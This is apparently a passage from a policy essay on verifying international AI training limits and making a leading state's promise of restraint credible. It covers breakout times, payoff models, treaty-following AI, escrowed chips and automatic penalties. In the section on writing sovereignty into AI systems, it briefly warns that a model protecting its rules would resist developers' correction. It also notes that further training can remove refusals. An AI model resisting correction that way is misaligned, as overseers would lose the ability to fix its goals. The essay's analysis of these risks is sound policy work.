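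Models are even easier to hide. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that once other states know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to convince them that it has deleted every copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on just a few. If such a model already existed when an agreement began, inspectors would have to watch even tiny clusters to be sure that nobody was using it. A state could also steal the other side's weights without training anything, so the limit would depend on how secure each side's laboratories were.

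This is why both MIRI papers focus on training. But Anthropic and OpenAI have already built models they consider too dangerous to release, and a treaty signed now could limit those models only by regulating their use. Neither paper gives a method for regulating use that inspectors could rely on today.

### Breakout time and time to respond

All these checks have to work within the violator's breakout time. The table gives illustrative figures for a secret run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations today, again assuming H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of between three and sixty a year according to estimates Barnett cites.

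| Hidden chips | Today | After a year of threefold progress | After a year of sixtyfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 12 hours |

Suppose that spies and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering the project, and that the other side then needs two months to confirm the discovery and respond. If the project uses 10,000 hidden chips and today's algorithms, the chance of discovering it in time is about 55 per cent. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the next year, a project started then has about a 12 per cent chance of being discovered in time. If they become sixty times as efficient, the chance is zero, because the training run ends long before the other side could respond.

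But a cheating state also has to gather the chips and build a site for them. If that takes a year and carries the same monthly risk of discovery, the chance of stopping the project in time rises from 12 to 75 per cent, and even in the sixtyfold case it is about 66 per cent. On these assumptions, the months before the training run offer a far better chance of catching the project than the run does, which supports the preference for tracking chips. This advantage disappears if the state hid its chips before the agreement began.

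A government could also break the limit openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. Everyone would know at once, but a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days and 10²⁷ in a month. Moving chips into large monitored sites makes secret cheating harder, but it also gathers the chips a government would need for an open breach. Secure processors that blocked connections between the chips after inspectors left would lengthen the breakout time, but only until the owner's engineers defeated them. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let rivals confirm it. That would also stop all the permitted uses that the draft was designed to preserve.

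After training a model, a state would still have to turn it into weapons, wealth or faster research to gain a decisive benefit. This gives its rivals more time, though nobody knows how much. Scher and colleagues think that AI able to automate AI research could produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years. If it takes only months, a two-month response is slow.

### Whether the chance to verify is running out

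Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide that they want to. Some of the changes that would weaken this ability are reversible in principle, such as a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Chips scattered among many owners would be difficult to collect. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can recall a file from the internet or make researchers forget a method.

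The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If efficiency instead grows sixtyfold each year, it would fit in less than 14 months. The coalition could lower the limit, but it would then have to police ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. The main way to check such limits is to interview human scientists, which becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

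Chip supply may also become harder to track. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips that American rules allow it to buy, because it wants to build its own supply chain, though he thinks China is probably many years behind (AsiaOne). American export controls keep many advanced chips out of China for now, which makes the chips there easier to count. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip factories, and foreign suppliers would have no records of what those factories produce.

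Delay also has some advantages for verification. Engineers could use the time to develop secure processors and computing centres that both sides trust, and further accidents might persuade leaders who now see no need for limits. The alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026 did more to revive US–China talks than years of expert warnings. Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early on the slow technical work and on tracking chips, which would also help a government that only wanted to regulate its own companies. Governments could do both without agreeing on where the limit should be.

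### Shared fear and the gain from defecting

Some supporters of a limit think that governments would comply largely out of fear. If both governments believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, neither would see an advantage in building it first, and each could believe the other's promise for the same reason that it kept its own. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition that was "very ASI-concerned" (ASI means artificial superintelligence) could bring in other countries or suppress their projects. They also make verification a central part of the draft rather than relying on fear alone.

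Barnett, who also favours restraint, explains why fear might not stop states from building a dangerous model. Such a model would be highly capable, so they would have strong reasons to build it, and they would probably disagree about how large the risk was. The temptation may be greatest with a model that automates research, because its dangers are less obvious than those of a weapon.

Whether a government keeps the agreement can depend on how likely it thinks superintelligence is to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose it values keeping the agreement at 0, building superintelligence first and surviving at 10, letting its rival do so at −10, and a catastrophe at −100. Let *d* be the chance that superintelligence causes the catastrophe, whoever builds it. Cheating on a rival that complies is then worth 10(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, which is negative if *d* is above about 9 per cent. Scher and colleagues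 report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A government that agreed with them would narrowly prefer to keep its promise.

The government would also have to trust its rival almost completely. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is cheating and will succeed unless this government cheats and gets there first. Complying is now worth −*r*[10(1 − *d*) + 100*d*]. If *d* is 10 per cent, the government should comply only if *r* is below about 5 per cent. If *d* is 20 per cent, that threshold rises to about 43 per cent. Ordinary suspicion can therefore destroy the agreement or leave it intact depending on a modest difference in how dangerous leaders think the technology is.

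Inspections and penalties can partly replace fear as a reason to comply. A government that put *d* at only 5 per cent would gain 4.5 by cheating on a rival that complied. If it had an even chance of being caught and stopped, and then faced a penalty of 5, it would expect to lose 0.25. The penalty must also be believable, and neither superpower can easily punish the other without hurting itself.

The public record suggests that neither government is yet as frightened as the self-enforcing argument requires. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA. Bessent welcomed the military agreement but said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access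 to chips in foreign data centres. Xi has spoken of guarding against AI's risks, but his negotiators dismissed American fears of runaway AI as recently as 2024. Leaders may be more worried than they say in public, and a serious accident could change their minds quickly. For now, both governments seem to see more to gain from staying ahead or catching up than from limiting training.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

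Governments could also reduce the gain from cheating by building AI systems that refuse to help with it, known as treaty-following AI. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers could train models to follow a set of agreed principles, including a refusal to violate international agreements. Such a model would decline to write the code for a banned training run or to falsify a data centre's records. The more a country's research depended on AI labour, the more a secret project would lose by doing without it.

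It is difficult to show that a government's AI will keep following the treaty. A rival would need to know that the model it examined is the one the government is using. Chips with a protected area for approved code could help confirm this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing ones can withstand a determined state. The government could also keep an older copy without the restriction, or remove it with further training, which may take far less computing than the training limit allows. Treaty-following AI would therefore need the same control over chips and weights as the rest of the agreement.

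A model would also have to interpret the treaty. In 1990, Germany and its partners agreed that Germany would decide what "deployed" meant, but an American and a Chinese model might each learn its own government's reading of a disputed clause. Before signing, the two governments could test both models on the same hard cases and settle any differences. That might be useful even if nobody trusted the models afterwards, because the negotiators would have to find the ambiguities in their text.

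In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make treaty-following feasible for the models of that time, but that it might be extremely hard for much more capable ones. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that developers cannot yet count on even simpler forms of obedience. The states most worried about misaligned AI would also have to rely on a possibly misaligned AI for their own compliance.

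## A leading state's promise not to use an AI advantage against rivals

Without an agreed limit on training, one country may pull far ahead of the others in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such a lead to threaten their survival. They call using a lead this way *trampling*, and *restraint* means showing that a state would not trample others even if it easily could. In their hardest case, AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and an American promise is all that protects China or Russia.

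The promise would leave the United States free to train and deploy any model it liked. It is a non-expansion pledge that limits how far the country extends its reach, and its breakout time, the time the country would need to break the pledge once it decided to, is close to zero.

Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of such a promise is to protect the United States from a preventive war, which would be terrible even if America won. This is their answer to some Americans who may see the promise as an undeserved favour to adversaries. The Cold War provides a precedent, because the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

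Private companies are building the most capable American models, but rivals may not distinguish between those companies and the US government. Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. A promise by the US government would therefore have to cover the AI systems it could buy or take from companies as well as those it owned.

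### Sabotage and preventive war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, rather than wait to find out whether that state was restrained. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat alone might deter states from provocative projects.

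Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that threats to attack a rival developing superintelligence would keep the peace. Spies could rarely learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could also prevent the strike. Each side would be threatening war over conditions neither could define, so Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience.

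In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war over AI to be low in each. This is a structured judgement about political pressures rather than a measured frequency, and they did not assess the technology itself. A later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds the danger greatest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to achieve them will stay ahead.

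Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AI monopoly than to prevent one. The leader may therefore be the one to start a war. The pledge against trampling that Patell and Guest discuss would not clearly forbid an American strike on Chinese data centres, because the strike might preserve the American lead without threatening China's survival. Chinese leaders could still see such a strike as a first step towards something worse. A promise that also ruled out attacks on a rival's AI programme would be more reassuring.

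Experts disagree about whether the advantage is attainable. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI will give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or a perfect defence against them. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and that the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. In his view, even a country with a vastly larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear power.

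If Fearon is right and every government knows it, rivals don't need an American promise, because their own weapons protect them. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thought the United States was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the main danger is the years of uncertainty before powerful AI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments careless.

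### Changes in power and in purpose

Patell and Guest single out two problems that a decisive strategic advantage makes worse. The first is the power shift that Fearon and Powell discuss. A rival can learn little from American behaviour today about how the United States would act once other countries could no longer constrain it. The second is that penalties become less effective, because a sum that would hurt the United States now might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

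The other is the type shift, a change in the state's aims. Most models of signalling assume that these aims stay the same, but new leaders take office and existing ones change their minds. An American president serves at most eight years, so a successor would probably have to keep a promise made well before the advantage arrived. Rivals may also expect leaders to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. No government has ever held so much power over all the others, so no leader has a record of refraining from using it.

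A RAND exercise gives this fear some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during a crisis over advanced AI. Participants who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, including ones that bypassed the normal process of government. They had nothing at stake, but officials in a real crisis would also be short of time and might be more frightened.

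### A model of the promise

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to this problem. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first decides whether to back a promise of restraint with a cost, *m*. Its rival sees the promise and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Each side loses *c* in a war. An aggressive leader gains *V* from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained one gains nothing. The rival loses more from exploitation than from war, or it would never attack. The table uses illustrative values of 100 for *V*, 30 for *c* and 200 for the rival's loss from exploitation, before adding any losses from a promise.

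| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| The leader exploits its advantage | 0 | 100 | −200 |
| The leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the leader tries to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost, a loss it takes whatever happens later. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid a war in which it would lose 30. An aggressive leader would accept a loss of up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100. The aggressive leader would therefore copy any signal that a restrained leader was willing to send, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

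Fearon's original model gives a different result because it concerns threats, and a state that is willing to fight has more reason to pay for a signal than one that is bluffing. With a promise of restraint, a leader with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being believed. Spreading the payments over several years does not make the promise more credible, because the leader pays the same amount whether it keeps or breaks the promise.

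Tying hands works better because the leader incurs the penalty *m* only if it exploits its advantage. An aggressive leader would gain 100 − *m* by doing so, so a penalty of 100 or more removes the temptation. Both kinds of leader can then make the promise and will keep it, so the rival can safely wait without knowing which kind it faces.

A promise can reveal the leader's intentions only if an aggressive leader also fears leaving its lead unused. Patell and Guest assume that it does, perhaps because the rival may build powerful AI of its own, and they count holding back as a loss of *r*. The aggressive leader can refuse to promise and be attacked, for a payoff of −30; promise and cheat, for 100 − *m*; or promise and hold back, for −*r*. It will refuse only if both other payoffs are −30 or lower, so *m* must be at least *V* + *c*, or 130, and *r* must be at least *c*, or 30.

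In that case only restrained leaders promise, and the rival attacks any leader that doesn't. The promise tells the rival which kind of leader it faces, but war follows whenever the leader is aggressive. If *r* were only 20, a penalty of 120 would be enough to keep the peace with both kinds, because an aggressive leader would rather hold back and lose 20 than be attacked and lose 30. A state seeking peace may thus do better with a penalty that makes both kinds of leader hold back than with one that only reveals which leaders are aggressive.

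The rival must also account for type shifts. If *p* is the probability that a restrained leader turns aggressive before the advantage arrives and then exploits it, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 200*p*. It should therefore wait only if *p* is at most 30/200, or 15 per cent.

Patell and Guest say that type shifts can undo the peaceful outcome of the basic model, but a penalty of 100 would also stop a leader who turned aggressive later, provided that leader still valued domination at 100. The 15 per cent limit matters if a later leader might value domination at, say, 150. It also matters in the extended version. With *r* at 40 and a penalty of 130, a leader who had promised sincerely and then turned aggressive would lose 30 by cheating and 40 by holding back, so it would cheat unless the penalty were raised to 140. A promise meant to last should therefore carry a penalty large enough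 to stop the worst leader likely to inherit it.

### How uncertainty helps

Rivals are unlikely to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is on course to get one and would want to use it against them.

Suppose a rival would lose 200 if trampled. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain the advantage and a 40 per cent chance that it would then be aggressive. The rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.4 × 200 = 24. That is less than the 30 it would lose in a war, so it waits, even though it considers aggression quite likely.

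The rival would become indifferent between attacking and not attacking if it raised its estimate of the chance of American aggression to 50 per cent. If it thought the AI advantage was 60 per cent likely, it would attack unless it put the chance of aggression at 25 per cent or less. As AI improves and the advantage seems more likely, the promise has to lower the rival's estimate of aggression further to prevent an attack.

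An attack may also fail. If it had only an even chance of stopping the American programme, the rival would lose 30 from the war and still face half of its expected loss from waiting. It should then attack only if that expected loss were above 60. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could also be far greater than 30, which helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely.

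A promise also need not last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, it has to trust American restraint only for those five years. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible when rivals are sure that the United States has the advantage and would use it aggressively, but much more feasible under realistic uncertainty. Modest measures could then keep a rival from attacking even if they would not stop a determined aggressor. But this reassurance works only while the rival remains uncertain, so a sudden demonstration of American superiority could undo it within weeks.

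### Whether audiences punish a broken assurance

Governments most often commit themselves through public promises, whose credibility depends largely on whether anyone punishes them for breaking one. Takei (2025) studied international reputation and assurances in East Asia and concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest report that work on coercion by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) indicates that a reputation for restraint also helps.

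In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers to isolate the effect of a detail such as a broken promise. But respondents are judging an imagined event and may react differently when their own country stands to gain from breaking the promise.

The experiments also cannot reproduce the situation that worries rivals most, in which one state has a decisive advantage. That state would no longer need the deals that other governments could refuse it, and its own voters might not mind if it broke its promise. American leaders would still have some reason to keep the promise, since they might prefer being admired for sharing the benefits of AI to ruling over a resentful world. In the model, that might be worth 20 or 30 to an aggressive leader, well short of 100.

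The American reputation for restraint is also disputed. Many Russian officials believe that NATO's enlargement broke the assurance James Baker gave in 1990. Historians' doubts about what he promised don't change how Russia would receive a similar assurance about AI. The United States would at least need to define in writing what counts as trampling a rival, so that both sides could recognise a breach.

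### Writing sovereignty into AI systems

The audiences expected to enforce a promise may not care whether it is kept. The United States could instead try to build restraint into the AI itself. Developers publish *model specifications*, documents that describe how they want a model to behave, and train the model to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China.

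In a modest version, the government would announce the rule, require a public process to change it, and audit any use of models that lack it. An official who wanted to use the models against another country would have to involve more people, any of whom might object or leak the plan. These steps would only slightly inconvenience an aggressive government, so adopting them would prove little about its intentions. Spending money to make models follow their specifications would also prove little, because developers want obedient models anyway.

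The ambitious version would make every American AI system refuse to help with trampling, whoever asked. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee* because it removes the option instead of penalising it. If it worked, it would hold however strong the temptation and even if the country's leader changed.

Training AI models to refuse to be used against rivals is far from working as a way to back this promise, for the same reasons as treaty-following AI. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and a rival cannot easily confirm which model a government is using. The rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no undeclared systems. Methods for checking AI training would help rule those out, but they reveal little about what a model will refuse to do.

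*Dual-use inventions* could also defeat the guarantee. A model that refused to design weapons might still discover a new material or a better way to detect submarines while doing ordinary science. American engineers could then use the discovery to build a weapon without asking the model for anything it was trained to refuse. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop its AI from doing much useful research, and so give up much of the reason for building it.

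Hardware could restrict dangerous capabilities more firmly than training does, but its proponents say the necessary technology may take several years to develop. Hardware restrictions would face the same problem with general research.

A guarantee about today's models would also have to carry over to the models that replace them. A restrained model might help to build an unrestrained successor, so each generation would have to refuse to work on the next unless the next had the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make a rule persist like that. Doing so would also be dangerous, because the same technique could just as easily lock in a malicious rule, and a model that protected its rules from change would resist developers' attempts to correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong.

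American policy has been moving in the opposite direction. Patell and Guest's paper is dated 23 February 2026, four days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use. A government that excludes a supplier for restricting what its armed forces can do seems unlikely to order every supplier to impose such restrictions for the benefit of foreign armed forces. A foreign government could reasonably treat the Anthropic dispute as better evidence of American intentions than anything written in a specification.

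### Congress and secret weapons

Giving Congress more control over the use of force would make it harder for a president to break the promise alone. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who uses force to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have found ways around it. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 the Justice Department said that strikes on Syria did not "rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense".

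New laws could leave the same gaps. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. It would not have covered an AI-enabled cyberattack that disabled a rival's forces in an afternoon without involving members of the armed forces. A law intended to reassure rivals would have to define the use of force by its effects.

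Covert action is even harder to control. The president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or can act first and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline and informing more committees.

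Such reforms address type shifts more than power shifts. They protect rivals against one reckless president, but not against a Congress that is just as eager to exploit the advantage. Congress could also repeal them, though the debate would probably give rivals some warning. Appointing officials known for respecting other countries' sovereignty helps in a similar way but is easier to reverse. Regular diplomacy can renew a promise each time the government changes and show whether rivals still believe it, but private assurances alone are weak evidence because any government can easily give them.

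Some measures could make a rival more likely to attack. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can limit reporting on some of them to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest propose that this exception no longer cover weapons derived from AI. But if a government announces rules for such weapons, rivals may think it has some. In the earlier illustration, suppose the announcement lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of American aggression from 40 to 30 per cent but raises its estimate of the advantage from 30 to 50 per cent. The rival's expected loss rises from 24 to 30, which brings it to the brink of attacking.

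### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

The United States could back its promise with a material penalty, which would not depend on voters or foreign opinion. It could place something valuable in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. In the model, this works like tying hands because an aggressive leader would hold back if the forfeit were worth at least 100 to it.

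If the United States put up money as collateral and got it back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead. The United States would keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it used its AI advantage against a rival, the host would seize or destroy the chips. Otherwise, the United States could keep using them indefinitely, so it would not need them back.

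A forfeit also has to stay valuable after the power shift. For example, a $600 billion forfeit is 2 per cent of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.2 per cent if AI has made that economy ten times larger. Chips would hold their value better than cash if computing power remained scarce, but a country with powerful AI might soon design much better chips and keep them at home.

The host would have to be willing to punish a state that could easily threaten the host's survival. An aggressive United States could attack the host at the same time as its main target, though this would be harder than attacking one country alone. If the host had only an even chance of following through, a forfeit worth 100 would deter only as much as a certain forfeit worth 50, so the United States would have to deposit twice as much for the same effect. Even before any attack, the chips would be exposed to theft, sabotage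 and a change of government in the host country, and American officials who spent years keeping advanced chips away from China would be reluctant to accept that risk.

A forfeit that expired some years after the advantage arrived would be easier to agree on. It would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up, and they would not have to trust the United States after that. Rivals who did not expect to catch up would gain little beyond a delay.

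### Weapons that can only defend

The United States could also limit what its weapons can do. In 1986, Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Robert Jervis thought a difference between defensive and offensive weapons was reassuring, and active shields would create that difference by design. Locks on nuclear weapons already prevent unauthorised firing, but they restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

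A shield must detect whether an attack has taken place, and both sides would have reason to make it fail. An American commander planning a first strike could fake an incoming attack to unlock the weapons, while a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. When negotiating the conditions for unlocking the weapons, each side would favour tests it secretly knew how to cheat.

A simpler rule, such as having a missile disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, would be easier to enforce because it depends only on the missile's location. But location signals can be faked, and the rule would prevent the missile from being used to retaliate as well as to attack first. The United States would be weakening its own deterrent to reassure a rival, so it would probably accept the rule only for weapons it didn't need for deterrence.

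Shields would not reassure rivals if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to win without them, or could quickly build replacements. Powerful AI would presumably speed up weapons design, which makes quick replacement a more serious worry. But imperfect shields could still help. If they made a first strike likely to fail while a defence remained likely to succeed, a rival would have less reason to attack early.

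### Automatic penalties

*Automatic degradation* would let the United States fire its weapons but penalise it for doing so, without relying on any foreign government to have the courage to act. For example, a device that detected an American first strike would cut the power to important military data centres.

The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. A legally automatic penalty can still depend on governments to carry it out. A switch inside a data centre would avoid that weakness, but the United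 States would physically control it.

False alarms would be a serious danger. A rival could forge convincing evidence of an American strike to shut down American data centres just before launching its own attack. An override would reduce this risk, but an aggressive government could use it to escape the penalty. The United States would be less likely to agree to a more severe penalty, because it would need to be more certain that nobody could trigger the penalty falsely.

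The United States could also build new systems outside the arrangement. Patell and Guest consider making building them a separate trigger, but this would again require verifying what a rival is building in secret. They describe escrow, shields and automatic penalties as speculative, think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and don't claim that it should.

Several weaker measures might together deter a leading state from breaking its promise, even if none could alone. If an aggressive leader would lose 20 in reputation, 40 through a forfeit and 50 through an automatic penalty, the total of 110 would exceed the 100 at stake. But these losses could all disappear at once, because a state strong enough to ignore foreign opinion may also be strong enough to recover the chips it forfeited and disable the switch that triggers the automatic penalty. A rival should therefore count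 only the penalties that would survive the shift in power.

### Leaving rivals able to hit back

A rival has less need to trust the United States if it can punish a broken promise itself. Patell and Guest mention that a crude, non-automatic kill switch may already exist, because Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon have maintained access to critical American infrastructure. Nuclear weapons also let a rival retaliate, on a much larger scale, if Fearon is right that AI will not neutralise them. Hendrycks and colleagues favour keeping this kind of balance, in which a rival can still retaliate. Patell and Guest treat that as a separate strategy, because such a rival does not face a decisive strategic advantage.

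American efforts to protect AI development could weaken that balance. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Mueller classes such protection as denial, which averts an attack by making it unlikely to succeed rather than by threatening punishment or offering reassurance. But a rival that expects to lose the ability to attack American data centres soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

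The United States could reduce that danger by, for example, hardening its data centres while promising not to interfere with Chinese or Russian nuclear forces. A rival could test this promise over time by watching for American attempts to track its submarines or break into its command networks. To keep the promise, the United States would have to leave those forces alone even after AI had given it a way to disable them.
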